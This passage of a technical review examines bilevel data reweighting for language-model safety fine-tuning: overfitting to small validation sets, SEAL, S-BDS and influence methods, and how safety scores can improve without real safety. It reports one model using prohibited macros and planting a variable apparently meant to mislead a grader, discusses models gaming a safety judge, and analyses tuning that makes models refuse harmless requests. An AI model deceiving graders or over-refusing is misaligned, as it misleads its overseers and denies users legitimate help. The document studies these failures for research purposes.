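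Bao and colleagues also assume that training restarts from the same point at every outer step, but most methods save computation by carrying on from the current model. Ding and colleagues derive limits for that case, as do Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*. Both groups find that the gap shrinks as 1/m. Their limits also don't grow with the number of steps when the inner and outer losses are both strongly convex, each outer step comes with a single inner step, and the step sizes are suitable.

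For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the two papers give very different upper limits on the gap. Ding and colleagues' limit grows slightly more slowly than the number of outer steps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' limit contains a factor of √2 for every outer step, which comes to about 10¹⁵ after 100 steps. An upper limit can be far above the actual gap, so both can be correct, and neither is a prediction of the gap's size.

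Ding and colleagues also give a limit that holds with a chosen probability instead of on average. One of its terms depends only on the size of the validation set. For 200 prompts and 95% confidence, that term alone is about 154 percentage points, even if the tuning is perfectly stable. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 190,000 prompts.

### What happened in experiments

Bao and colleagues (2021) ran the clearest test of hypergradient reweighting, using small image classifiers. They took 2,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and mislabelled each with 50% probability. Each training image had its own weight. The validation set had 200 images and the test set 1,000. Good weights would reduce the influence of the mislabelled images, much as the developer wants to reduce the influence of harmful answers that nobody has marked.

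With many inner and outer steps, the validation loss kept falling while the test loss rose, but very few steps barely improved the validation loss. A smaller inner step size delayed the overfitting, as the theory implies, since the limit depends on both the step size and the number of steps.

Bao and colleagues then gave random search the same training procedure and found no overfitting in any setting. But its validation loss was clearly higher than the hypergradient method's, and its test loss was relatively poor. The hypergradient method's validation loss was a less reliable guide to test loss, but with a suitable number of steps the method could produce the better model. When Bao and colleagues reduced the number of adjustable settings, random search matched the hypergradient method on validation loss and did better on the test set, because the hypergradient method still overfitted badly.

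In Bao and colleagues' other task, the adjustable numbers were about 200,000 parameters of a layer that extracts features from images of handwritten characters. Even 10,000 random tries failed to lower the validation loss noticeably. The researchers prove that the number of tries random search needs grows exponentially with the number of settings, so it isn't a practical way for a developer to tune 10,000 separate weights. The score would overstate results only slightly, but the weights would be hardly better than arbitrary ones.

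Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported a similar reweighting experiment in 2024, with 2,000 validation images instead of 200 and without restarting the inner training. With 32 inner steps per outer step, the test error began to rise after about 3,000 outer steps, so ten times as much validation data did not prevent overfitting when tuning went on long enough. When they tried 500 validation images, both the validation and test errors went up. This mainly shows that the learned weights were worse, though they take it as evidence that more validation data narrows the gap between the two errors.

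The most extreme demonstration involves settings other than example weights. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization By Way Of PAC-Bayes Bound Minimization*, Cherian, Taube and colleagues (2020) gave every parameter of an image classifier its own penalty for being large. For ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, they tuned more than 12 million penalties on 50 validation images. Every tuned model reached at least 98% accuracy on those images, but accuracy on new images was substantially lower. The training set also had only 50 images, so the models had little to learn from.

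The ratio of adjustable numbers to validation items varied widely across these experiments. Bao and colleagues' MNIST task had 10 weights per validation image, and Cherian and colleagues' ResNet-18 task had about 240,000 penalties. The developer has 50 weights per prompt, five times the ratio at which Bao and colleagues saw overfitting. But the ratio alone doesn't determine the gap, because many combinations of weights may lead to nearly the same model.

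Even a linear model can overfit a validation set. Cherian and colleagues generated 500 items, each with 500 input features and a random label that no model could predict. They split the items equally into training and validation sets and added features to a linear model whenever doing so improved the validation score. The procedure kept adding features, and the models with better validation scores did worse on new data.

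### Narrowing the gap

#### Regularising the weights

Regularisation adds a penalty to discourage extreme solutions. Bao and colleagues test one on the example weights, in the outer problem, and another on the model's parameters, in the inner problem:

$$\text{outer: } L_V + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\lambda\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{inner: } L_{\text{train}} + \frac{\nu}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The constants μ and ν set the strength of the penalties. The method stores each example's weight as a number λ_i, which an S-shaped function converts to a value between 0 and 1. When every λ_i is zero, all the weights are 0.5, so the outer penalty pulls the solution towards equal weights, or ordinary training. An example can keep an unusual weight only if that lowers the validation loss by enough to offset the penalty. S-BDS, a safety-guided data selection method that the next section covers, uses entropy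 regularisation.

In theory both penalties make tuning more stable, and each reduced overfitting in most of Bao and colleagues' experiments. Neither was better overall. Using both was usually slightly worse than using the better one alone, and too strong a penalty could make training unstable. A penalty that stops the method from fitting quirks of the 200 prompts may also reduce safety by stopping it from lowering the weights of harmful examples to zero.

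Cherian and colleagues' penalty compares gradients instead. It grows when the training data and the validation data push the parameters in different directions during training. When they added two features that predicted the labels to the noise experiment, the penalised method selected only those two. On image classifiers, the method improved accuracy on new images by an average of 12% over a simpler safeguard. This comparison is somewhat generous because they chose the penalty's strength by looking at performance on new data, but they report similar results for a wide range of strengths. They derive the penalty from an upper bound on the generalisation gap, but acknowledge that the bound they prove is too loose to be informative, so the evidence for the method is that the penalty rose and fell with the measured gap.

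#### Stopping early

Both the theory and the experiments suggest stopping before the weights fit the validation set too closely, but the best stopping point varies by dataset. Zhou and colleagues tuned a separate penalty for each parameter of a linear classifier, using different numbers of inner steps. Increasing the steps from 64 to 256 lowered test accuracy from 82.0% to 71.2% on a small heart-disease dataset, but raised it from 76.8% to 83.3% on a1a, a larger dataset.

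The developer can't use the validation loss to decide when to stop, because it keeps falling after overfitting begins, so they need a second set of prompts to compare the models saved at different stages. Those prompts then become validation data too, but the resulting overstatement is limited. With 200 prompts and 50 saved models, the fixed-list formula puts the expected gap at 9.9 points at most. The real gap should be much smaller, because neighbouring models are nearly identical. An unbiased final score would still require a third, sealed set.

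#### Averaging over several splits

Zhou and colleagues make the hypergradient depend less on any particular validation set. They split the data into training and validation sets in several ways, compute a hypergradient for each split, and average the results. They tested this on digit images, half of them with wrong labels, using 8,000 images for training and 2,000 for validation. The full method raised a small neural network's test accuracy from 85.9% to 91.2%, but it also updates the weights more often than the baseline, so averaging may not explain the whole gain. Adding only the averaging to two other methods raised accuracy by 0.2 to 2.5 points.

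Adding splits helps only up to a point. On one dataset, results improved up to 20 splits and then got worse. On another, they improved up to 80 and were worse at 160. Zhou and colleagues recommend five or ten. In theory, averaging over U splits divides the upper bound on the hypergradient's variance by U, but this assumes the splits are independent. Splits of a single dataset share most of their items, so the real benefit should be smaller.

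The developer with a refusal test will find this hard to use. Zhou and colleagues assume that training and validation data come from the same distribution, so any item can serve as either. Here the training data are ordinary fine-tuning examples and the validation data are harmful prompts. Mixing them would mean training on the test prompts. Keeping the training set fixed and dividing only the 200 prompts into five groups of 40 makes no difference, because the average of the five validation gradients equals the gradient on all 200.

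### Assumptions that fail for language models

The theory of hypergradient tuning assumes a smooth, bounded loss. An ASR is not smooth, and its usual substitute, the negative logarithm of the probability of a safe answer, has no maximum. A developer could cap the substitute, but the theory would still limit only the gap in the substitute loss, and the gap in the ASR could be larger. The fixed-list formula avoids this problem because it works directly with yes-or-no verdicts.

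The training procedures differ as well. Bao and colleagues' proof requires the outer step size to shrink in proportion to one over the number of steps taken, which they acknowledge departs from practice. Their analysis covers unrolling but not implicit differentiation, so it doesn't apply to BLISS, the pretraining method described earlier. Zhou and colleagues' limits assume a strongly convex training loss, which language models don't have, as do the most favourable results from Ding and colleagues and from Zhang, Chen and colleagues. Even where the assumptions hold, the limits contain constants that a developer can't practically measure for a model with billions of parameters, such as the fastest rate at which the gradient can change.

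Every formula here also assumes that the validation items are independent draws, a less technical assumption that can matter more. Safety tests often contain several versions of the same request. Suppose the 200 prompts are really 50 requests with four phrasings each, and a model always treats all four alike. The test then contains only 50 independent verdicts. If the developer again picks the best of 100 candidates whose true ASR is 10%, the winner's average score drops from 5.1% to about 1.3%.

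## What have studies of safety-guided data selection measured?

Most of the overfitting experiments described so far used small image classifiers, but at least four studies have used safety data to choose what a language model learns from. Shen and colleagues built SEAL to filter unsafe examples out of a fine-tuning set. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapted SEAL to medical chatbots and called the new version S-BDS. Zhang and colleagues looked for a single refusal that could repair a model after harmful fine-tuning. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one example's weight changed slightly.

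| Study | Validation data | Signal | Final safety tests | Relation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 112,000 ordinary instruction-following examples | Loss on reference answers | HEx-PHI and Anthropic HH | Different datasets |
| Shi and colleagues | 25,000 medical answers revised for safety | Loss on reference answers | PatientSafetyBench, 466 questions | Different questions, same five risk categories |
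| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful prompts from the fine-tuning data, usually 100 | Difference from the original model's answers | HEx-PHI and AdvBench, 330 and 520 prompts | No candidate refusal shares a prompt with either test |
| Luo and colleagues | 300 harmful prompts | Probability of reference refusals | Nine benchmarks | Three of the nine also supplied the validation prompts |

All four signals are smooth. None of the studies uses an ASR to adjust the weights, which is what the developer with 200 prompts wants to do. Their results are therefore better evidence about whether safety-guided selection works than about how far an ASR overstates safety once the weights have been tuned to it.

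### How SEAL ranks examples

SEAL is a penalty method with the same two copies of the model as ScaleBiO, but its weights belong to individual examples. Every example i has an adjustable number ω_i, and a softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights σ_i that add up to one. If θ is the copy that also learns from the validation set and θ̂ is the other, the update after drawing example j is

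$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha\,\big[\ell(\theta; z_j) - \ell(\hat\theta; z_j)\big]\,\nabla\sigma_j(\omega)$$

where α is a step size. An example loses weight if θ fits it worse than θ̂ does.

Shen and colleagues drop the second copy in their experiments to save memory. They argue that a large enough model could fit every fine-tuning example almost perfectly, which would make the second loss roughly zero. The update then depends only on ℓ(θ; z_j), so examples with a high loss fall in the ranking. A harmful answer may have a high loss because it conflicts with the validation data, but a harmless answer may also have one because its wording is unusual. The lowest-ranked examples in the Llama 3 experiment include an encouraging reply to someone who wants to train a dog to attack people and a harmless sentence about where the European University Association has its headquarters.

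Once the ranking is finished, SEAL keeps the top 80% of the examples and fine-tunes a new model on them with equal weights.

The validation set is 112,000 examples from SlimOrca, a general instruction-following dataset, rather than a collection of refusals. The fine-tuning data combine another 90,000 SlimOrca examples with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones from elsewhere. A selector could therefore do well just by recognising SlimOrca examples. They make up 80% of the fine-tuning data, the same share that SEAL keeps, so a selector that recognised them perfectly would remove every potentially unsafe example.

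In the S-BDS experiment, too, recognising one model's writing style would be enough to make a perfect selection. Shi and colleagues started with online conversations between patients and doctors, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite 45,000 of the doctors' answers to make them safer. Clinicians checked 25,000 of the rewritten answers, which became the validation set. The other 20,000 were combined with 5,000 original answers that GPT-5.6 Sol had rated as high-risk, making a pool of 25,000 candidates. S-BDS keeps 20,000 candidates, the same as the number of rewritten answers in the pool.

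The selectors had to find the right examples without labels. A developer with real data would face a harder problem, because they wouldn't know what share of the examples to remove, and the harmful ones might look much like the rest.

#### Keeping the weights spread out

S-BDS changes SEAL by adding an entropy penalty to the outer problem. If p_i is example i's share of the total weight, the penalty is λ times

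$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i$$

This sum is lowest when the shares are equal. For four examples, it is −1.39 with equal shares and rises to −0.17 if one example has 97% of the weight and the others have 1% each.

Without the penalty, SEAL's weights can concentrate on a few examples. When Shi and colleagues ran SEAL on its original data with Llama 3.1, the top 5% of examples had 42% of the weight without the penalty and 13% with it. The penalty also raised the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would spread the weight as evenly, from 21% of the dataset to 78%.

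Concentration matters because the softmax makes each update proportional to the example's current weight. Once an example's weight is close to zero, it barely changes, so the example's place in the ranking stops improving. The 80% cut-off falls among these low-weight examples. The penalty might also reduce overfitting to the validation set, as Bao and colleagues' penalty on example weights did for image classifiers. But Shi and colleagues introduced theirs to improve the ranking, and their comparisons don't isolate its effect on overfitting.

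### A guarantee about the validation loss

Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, ask when SEAL's kind of selection beats direct mixing, which trains on the fine-tuning and validation data together. Direct mixing minimises ρ times the fine-tuning loss plus 1 − ρ times the validation loss. They prove that selection gives a lower validation loss whenever ρ is above

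$$\rho_c = \frac{\Delta_{\text{sft}}}{\Delta_{\text{val}} + \Delta_{\text{sft}}}$$

Here Δ_sft is the smallest amount by which validation loss exceeds its minimum among the models that fit the fine-tuning data best. Δ_val is the lowest fine-tuning loss among the models that fit the validation data best. If these are 0.1 and 0.4, selection does better whenever the fine-tuning data get more than 20% of the weight in the mixture.

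The proof assumes that the model can fit every fine-tuning example perfectly, and that at least one of those examples, but not the set as a whole, is fully compatible with the validation data. Under these assumptions, selection puts all its weight on compatible examples, whereas direct mixing weights all examples equally.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the best solution reaches the lowest validation loss that any model could reach, including a model trained on the validation set itself. A large model can fit a few compatible examples in many ways, and this version of the bilevel problem allows the outer optimization to select the fit with the lowest validation loss. The validation data then shape the model's parameters directly. This removes the protection that comes from influencing the model only through example weights, and it makes the validation score harder to trust. SEAL regains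 some of that protection by training a new model on the selected examples, although the theorem doesn't cover the new model.

### Does selection beat choosing at random?

Shen and colleagues measure safety by win rate. GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a model fine-tuned on all the data, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The win rate doesn't show how often either model gives harmful answers. In the example the researchers use to explain the method, both answers begin by declining to help with hacking, but the losing answer then recommends online tutorials.

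The SEAL paper compared its method with random selection, DSIR and SafeInstr. DSIR picks examples whose word patterns resemble the validation set. SafeInstr keeps all the data and adds safety examples amounting to 2% or 3% of the dataset. The paper tested the resulting models on HEx-PHI, which contains harmful requests, and Anthropic HH, which contains conversations that test both helpfulness and harmlessness.

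| Method | Llama 3 8B: HEx-PHI | Anthropic HH | SlimOrca | Merlinite-7B: HEx-PHI | Anthropic HH | SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 56.3 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| DSIR | 54.0 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 62.3 | 53.0 |
| SafeInstr | 64.5 | 58.0 | 54.2 | 62.9 | 64.4 | 53.6 |
| SEAL | 69.3 | 60.2 | 53.9 | 61.5 | 76.7 | 55.8 |
| SEAL and SafeInstr | 77.3 | 67.2 | 53.9 | 64.9 | 76.4 | 53.8 |

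SEAL beat random selection on HEx-PHI by 13 points with Llama 3 and by 11.5 with Merlinite. SafeInstr, which learns no weights, achieved much of this improvement and did slightly better than SEAL with Merlinite. With the smaller Pythia-2.8B, random selection was one point ahead of SEAL on HEx-PHI, though SEAL was eight points ahead on Anthropic HH.

The advantage over random selection also depends on how much data the developer keeps. The next table shows gains in win rate compared with fine-tuning Merlinite on all the data. The safety column averages the gains on HEx-PHI and Anthropic HH, and the hours include ranking time. Shen and colleagues ranked the examples with two smaller models, Pythia-2.8B and Phi-3-mini.

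| Data kept | Selection | Safety gain (points) | SlimOrca gain (points) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Random | 15.2 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 20% | SEAL with Pythia | 14.5 | 4.7 | 17 |
| 20% | SEAL with Phi-3 | 14.2 | 3.3 | 23 |
| 80% | Random | 5.0 | 5.0 | 13 |
| 80% | SEAL with Pythia | 15.7 | 4.8 | 27 |
| 80% | SEAL with Phi-3 | 19.1 | 5.8 | 33 |

When 20% of the data was kept, random selection was as good for safety as SEAL and took a fraction of the time. A random fifth of the data still contains about 4,400 potentially unsafe examples, so random selection probably did well because the model trained less, which leaves more of its original safety intact. When 80% was kept, SEAL was 11 to 14 points ahead. SEAL is therefore most useful to developers who want to keep most of their data. Tests of such methods should include a shorter training run on random data as a baseline.

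SEAL had little effect when there was nothing harmful to remove. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 with 49,900 harmless examples and kept 90% of them. Averaged over the three tests, SEAL gained 1.5 points over fine-tuning on all the examples, and random selection gained 0.8. On HEx-PHI, random selection did slightly better than SEAL.

The S-BDS results also need to be compared with those from random selection. The measure is the safe rate, the share of answers to PatientSafetyBench's 466 patient questions that GPT-4 scores as 1 or 2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

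| Selection | Llama 3.1 8B: safe rate | Qwen3 8B: safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 examples | 57.3% | 79.8% |
| Random 20,000 | 62.9% | 81.8% |
| SEAL | 64.7% | 82.6% |
| S-BDS | 69.3% | 85.6% |

S-BDS beat SEAL, the next best method, by 4.64 points on Llama and 3.00 on Qwen, or about 22 and 14 questions, without an obvious loss of medical ability. On HealthBench, which grades medical answers against doctors' criteria, S-BDS had the best score of any selection method on Llama and was 0.64 points behind the best on Qwen.

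Dropping a random fifth of the examples raised Llama's safe rate by 5.6 points, more than S-BDS's lead over SEAL. Random removal barely changes the proportion of unsafe examples, so shorter training or chance must explain most of that rise. The lead appeared on both models, which counts in its favour, but Shi and colleagues used a single random seed, so repeated runs would be needed to show how much of the lead comes from better selection.

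### Changing weights or changing answers

Luo and colleagues tested reweighting on data that already included carefully chosen safety examples. Their influence score uses the same formula as the implicit hypergradient, except that it predicts the probability of the reference refusals instead of a loss. They computed it once for a trained model, whereas SEAL updates its example weights throughout training. They ranked 64,000 training examples for OLMo2-7B and selected 1,600 from each end of the ranking. Then they retrained the model after doubling the weights of a selected group, deleting the group, or replacing its answers.

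Doubling the weights of the examples that were supposed to strengthen refusal made the model slightly worse on all five tests of refusing harmful requests, by 1.0 to 3.3 points. Deleting the examples that were supposed to weaken refusal made it worse on four of the five. These changes are small and could be noise, but they show no sign of the predicted improvement. Similar experiments on declining to answer unanswerable questions had inconsistent effects across four models, and using larger or smaller weights didn't help.

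One likely reason is that an influence score predicts the effect of a tiny change in one weight, while the experiment made large changes to 1,600 weights at once. The data may also have contained few examples worth removing. SEAL and S-BDS both used pools in which a fifth of the examples were deliberately chosen to be potentially unsafe, and SEAL's benefit nearly vanished on harmless data. Reweighting would probably not help much for a developer whose 10,000 examples are mostly clean.

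Replacing answers worked better. When Luo and colleagues replaced the answers in the 1,600 examples at the supposedly helpful end of the ranking with refusals, all five refusal scores rose. On harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised and undisguised requests, the score rose from 0.792 to 0.880. On XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, it fell from 0.516 to 0.252, and the researchers conclude that the model had started to refuse harmless requests. But the score on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which should also fall if a model refuses too much, rose from 0.644 to 0.764.

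Xiao and colleagues also propose changing answers, because removing a question with its bad answer makes the training data less varied. Their method keeps the question, has the current model write several new answers, and gives more weight to those that best match the validation data.

### One refusal that repairs a model

Zhang and colleagues tried to find the smallest dataset that would restore a model's safety. They damaged several models by fine-tuning them on harmful examples. They collected 256 harmful requests, paired each with a refusal written by Llama 2, and used bilevel selection to pick one pair. The safety part of the outer objective is a KL divergence, which measures how much the repaired model's probability distribution over answers to harmful prompts differs from the original model's. The selected pair was a request for ways to get around security checks and a brief refusal.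 They trained the damaged models on this pair for ten passes.

| Model | Original ASR | ASR after 100 harmful examples | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The attack success rate of GPT-4.1 also fell to zero after a repair with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service required. The models kept their skills. For example, Llama 3 had learned to write database queries from data mixed with harmful examples, and the repair lowered its score on that task only from 97.3 to 97.1.

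To explain why one example is enough, Zhang and colleagues examined the gradient of the loss on a refusal. They broke the gradient in each part of the network into separate directions and found that the 20 largest accounted for 86% to 95% of its total squared size, depending on the model. The main directions from a single general refusal overlapped with those from the whole candidate set by 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also report that these directions are nearly opposite to those of harmful fine-tuning. If so, most refusals push the parameters the same way, and training on one can have much the same effect as training on hundreds.

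The same results also suggest that the test is very easy to pass once a model has been reminded to refuse. On a damaged Llama 2 model with an ASR of 95.2%, the researchers tried 14 refusals one at a time. The least effective, a refusal to write malware, reduced the ASR to 16.4%. Three general refusals each reduced it to 0.3% or less. If almost any refusal produces a good score, the score can't show whether the bilevel search chose well. Several candidates tie at zero, and even zero failures on 330 independent prompts is compatible with a true ASR of up to 0.9%, at 95% confidence.

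Both readings could be right. Refusing may depend on a few directions in the model, and the test may measure little more than how far the model has moved along them. All three repaired models in the table had a lower ASR than the original, even though the objective was to match it. This suggests that the repair made them more inclined to refuse than the original was.

Testing whether that is an improvement would require asking the repaired models harmless questions that sound dangerous. The usefulness tests covered database queries, mathematics, summaries, general knowledge and conversation, and none was designed to check this. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues added the repair directions directly to the model's parameters. When they scaled the change to more than 1.2 times its normal size, the model began refusing too many harmless requests.

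### How close were the final tests to the validation data?

SEAL didn't use its two safety tests to set its weights, so its gains can't come from overfitting the weights to the test prompts. On its third test, SlimOrca, SEAL had a lower win rate on Llama 3 than DSIR or SafeInstr, even though its validation set also came from SlimOrca, which might have given it an unusual advantage. Lowering the loss on SlimOrca's reference answers evidently didn't produce the answers that GPT-4 rated best.

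The study by Luo and colleagues allows a rough comparison between tests that supplied validation prompts and tests that did not. They set aside 100 validation prompts each from HarmBench, WildJailbreak and WildGuard to compute the influence scores, and used all three benchmarks in the final evaluation. Replacing answers raised the scores on harmful prompts from these benchmarks by 1.8, 8.8 and 1.5 points, an average of 4.0. On two other tests of resistance to disguised requests, which supplied no validation prompts, the gains were 5.7 and 4.0 points, an average of 4.9. The improvement therefore carried over to other sources. The evidence is limited because it covers one model and five tests, and WildGuard's score started at 0.937, which left little room for improvement.

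In S-BDS, the validation data and the test are more closely linked. PatientSafetyBench covers five risks: harmful advice, overconfident diagnosis, practising medicine without a licence, misinformation and discrimination. Shi and colleagues based their instructions for rewriting the validation answers on the same five risks, and rated the original answers on nearly the same scale they used to grade the final ones. The benchmark therefore tested the model on new questions but with a familiar definition of a safe answer. The result shows that the model learned to meet this definition, but not whether it also became safer in ways the five categories miss.

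The researchers checked GPT-4's safety judgements against those of clinicians, who labelled 480 answers as safe or unsafe without knowing which model had written them. Two clinicians assessed each answer, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4 agreed with their verdicts 88.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73.

GPT-4 agreed well with the clinicians overall, but this is less reassuring when the difference between methods is small. For Qwen, GPT-4 agreed with the clinicians on 92.5% of SEAL's answers and 85% of S-BDS's, with 40 answers in each group. S-BDS led SEAL by only 3 points on that model, and the agreement rates don't show whether GPT-4's mistakes favoured one of them.

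None of the four studies' main results compare the selected model's score on its validation data with its score on fresh items of the same kind, so they don't measure the generalisation gap for safety-guided selection. Shen and colleagues could have estimated this gap by comparing the new model's loss on the 112,000 validation examples with its loss on unused SlimOrca examples. The final safety scores can't replace this comparison, because they measure something different from the validation loss.

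Even a small gap in these experiments would not have shown that the safety score stays reliable for the developer with 200 prompts. That developer has 50 weights for every prompt, whereas SEAL and S-BDS each had as many validation examples as weights.

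## How can a safety score improve when the model is no safer?

Suppose the developer collects thousands of fresh prompts in the style of the original 200, and the tuned model's ASR on them is just as low. That rules out overfitting to particular prompts, but the model may still be no safer in use. The developer cares about how the model behaves with real users, and the ASR is only a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for that. It measures how one judge marks answers to one kind of prompt.

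### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which comes from economic policy, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways this happens into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each can occur when example weights are tuned to a safety score.

The regressional mode can occur whenever a proxy partly measures something other than its target. Suppose the judge sometimes marks a refusal as harmful because it discusses the dangerous subject at length. Models that refuse briefly then get a lower ASR without being any safer. If candidate weightings differ in both safety and brevity, the one with the lowest ASR will probably be safer than average and also briefer than average. If both contribute equally to the differences in ASR, only about half of the winner's lead comes from safety. Picking the best of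 100 candidates on a noisy test inflates the winner's score in the same way, but adding prompts reduces that error, while it would not stop the judge from mislabeling long refusals.

In the extremal mode, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range stops holding at the extremes. When the weights are close to equal, a lower ASR may well mean that the model better distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. But putting nearly all the weight on refusals could bring the ASR to 0% by producing a model that refuses every request.

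The causal mode occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. The model mentioned earlier that apologises and then complies is an example. Careful models often begin a refusal with an apology, but learning to apologise doesn't make a model careful.

In the adversarial mode, someone with a different goal responds to the measure. For example, a data supplier that earns more when its examples receive high weights has a reason to fill its dataset with refusals of requests that resemble the developer's test.

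Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that a symptom alone doesn't identify which of these four modes occurred. A low ASR followed by harmful answers in real use could result from any of them, so the developer would need evidence of how the score improved.

### Two weightings with the same score

Suppose 190 of the 200 prompts contain an alarm word, such as "malware" or "bomb", and the other ten describe something harmful in neutral language. The developer finds two weightings with an ASR of 5%. The first produces a model that recognises the purpose of 95% of harmful requests, however users word them. The second produces a model that refuses any prompt containing an alarm word and complies with all others, so it fails on the ten neutral prompts.

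The developer then rewrites each of the 200 requests twice, once as a paraphrase and once as a multi-turn conversation that splits the request into several innocent-sounding messages. An alarm word remains in only 50 of the paraphrases and 20 of the conversations.

| Test | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Original 200 prompts, ASR | 5% | 5% |
| Fresh prompts in the same style, ASR | 5% | 5% |
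| Paraphrases, ASR | 5% | 75% |
| Multi-turn versions, ASR | 5% | 90% |
| Harmless questions with an alarm word, share refused | 5% | 100% |

Neither weighting has a generalisation gap, and no number of extra prompts in the original style would separate them.

A hypergradient method may drift towards the second weighting. Suppose one parameter controls refusal in response to alarm words and another controls refusal in response to harmful purposes. A validation prompt with an alarm word has the gradient (1, 1), because changing either parameter would help. A neutral prompt has the gradient (0, 1). The average over the 200 prompts is (0.95, 1). A training example that refuses an openly dangerous request also has the gradient (1, 1), and one that refuses a disguised request has the gradient (0, 1). Their dot products with the average validation gradient are 1.95 and 1. A one-step update therefore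 raises the weight of the open refusal almost twice as much, although the model may have more to learn from the disguised one.

Real models may not separate a request's wording from its purpose so neatly. Zhang and colleagues found that different refusals push the parameters in similar directions, which suggests that training on refusals of openly harmful requests also helps with disguised ones. When Luo and colleagues replaced training answers with refusals, the model improved on disguised requests from benchmarks that had supplied no validation prompts. This is evidence that their model did not rely entirely on alarm words, but they changed the answers, and a method that changes only the example weights might behave differently. A direct test would remove the alarm words from the requests while keeping their meaning, then compare the ASR of the tuned model with that of a model trained on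 equally weighted examples.

### Fitting one judge

A judge's mistakes can also lower the score. Suppose a judge misses half the harmful answers that come with a warning such as "for educational purposes only". Before tuning, the model gives harmful answers to 10% of the prompts, never with a warning, and its ASR is 10%. Tuning then shifts the weights towards examples that contain warnings. The model still gives harmful answers to 10% of the prompts but now adds a warning to each, so its ASR falls to 5%. The same drop would appear on fresh prompts if the same judge graded them.

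Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar case from training. The task prohibited macros, which are small automated scripts, but the model used them anyway and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model did not mention such a plan in its own text. Anthropic called the phenomenon rare and did not test whether the hidden reasoning about a grader caused the behaviour.

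A second judge can show whether an improvement depends on the first one. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used a second judge to test agents, models that act through software tools, on ToolEmu's 144 simulated tasks. In one task, a user asks to increase the dose of a patient's diabetes drug but doesn't specify the new dose. Before training, the model Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and changed the prescription.

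Plaut's experiment had four steps:

1. Run 27 models on all 144 tasks, which gave 3,888 records of their actions.
2. Have two evaluator models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, separately score every record from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.
3. Pair records of the same task whose scores differ by at least 2, and train four models, three of which were among the 27, to favour the better record in each pair, using only one evaluator's scores. This method is called direct preference optimisation.
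4. Test each trained model on 72 tasks left out of its training, with the other evaluator as the judge.

Safety scores rose sharply even when measured by a different evaluator from the one used in training. When Plaut then trained the safer models to be more helpful, 84% of the safety gain remained on average. The models had therefore learned more than the quirks of the training evaluator. But the main results include only the different evaluator's scores. Measuring how much of the gain came from those quirks would also require the training evaluator's scores for the same models.

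The two evaluators disagreed about how safe models were. Before any of Plaut's training, Qwen 3 32B gave 27 of 28 model versions higher safety scores than GPT-5 mini did. It also rated GPT-4.1 as safer than the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, by 1.77 to 1.67, while GPT-5 mini rated GPT-4.1 as less safe, by 1.34 to 1.72. But both evaluators used the same instructions and the same list of risks for each task. A model that learned to satisfy those instructions without being safe could score well with either, so changing the evaluator doesn't remove every mistake they share.

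Plaut used the evaluators' scores to choose training pairs, which resembles data selection, but did not adjust the choice based on how the trained models scored. Bilevel reweighting makes that adjustment, so it has more opportunity to exploit a judge. How much it does so in practice remains to be measured.

### Refusing more of everything

A test that contains only harmful prompts can't penalise a model for refusing harmless ones. SEAL may make this problem worse because it averages the training loss over the tokens in an answer. Suppose the first five tokens settle whether the model refuses. They carry half the weight in a ten-token refusal, but only 2.5% in a 200-token answer that explains the danger and suggests an alternative. The short refusal therefore pushes the model about 20 times as hard towards refusing. If that push lowers the validation loss, tuning will favour curt refusals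 over careful ones. The formula implies this effect, but an experiment would be needed to measure its size.

The effect of tuning on users depends on how often they make each kind of request. Suppose that out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 2,000 are harmless but sound dangerous. If tuning lowers the ASR from 6% to 2%, it prevents four harmful answers. If it also raises the refusal rate on these harmless requests from 5% to 25%, the model refuses 400 more of them.

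In ToolEmu, an agent that refuses a task completely typically gets the full 3 points for safety and 0 for helpfulness. An agent that gathers information, works out a safe approach and then acts can get 3 for both. Plaut's training data included such behaviour, and across the records the two scores were almost unrelated, with an R² of 0.01. (R² measures how well a straight line predicts one quantity from the other, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly.) But across the trained models, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness, with an R² of 0.77. The first figure compares scores on single task records, and the second compares changes in models' average scores. A proxy that looks unrelated to helpfulness in existing data can still reduce helpfulness when a model is trained to improve that proxy.

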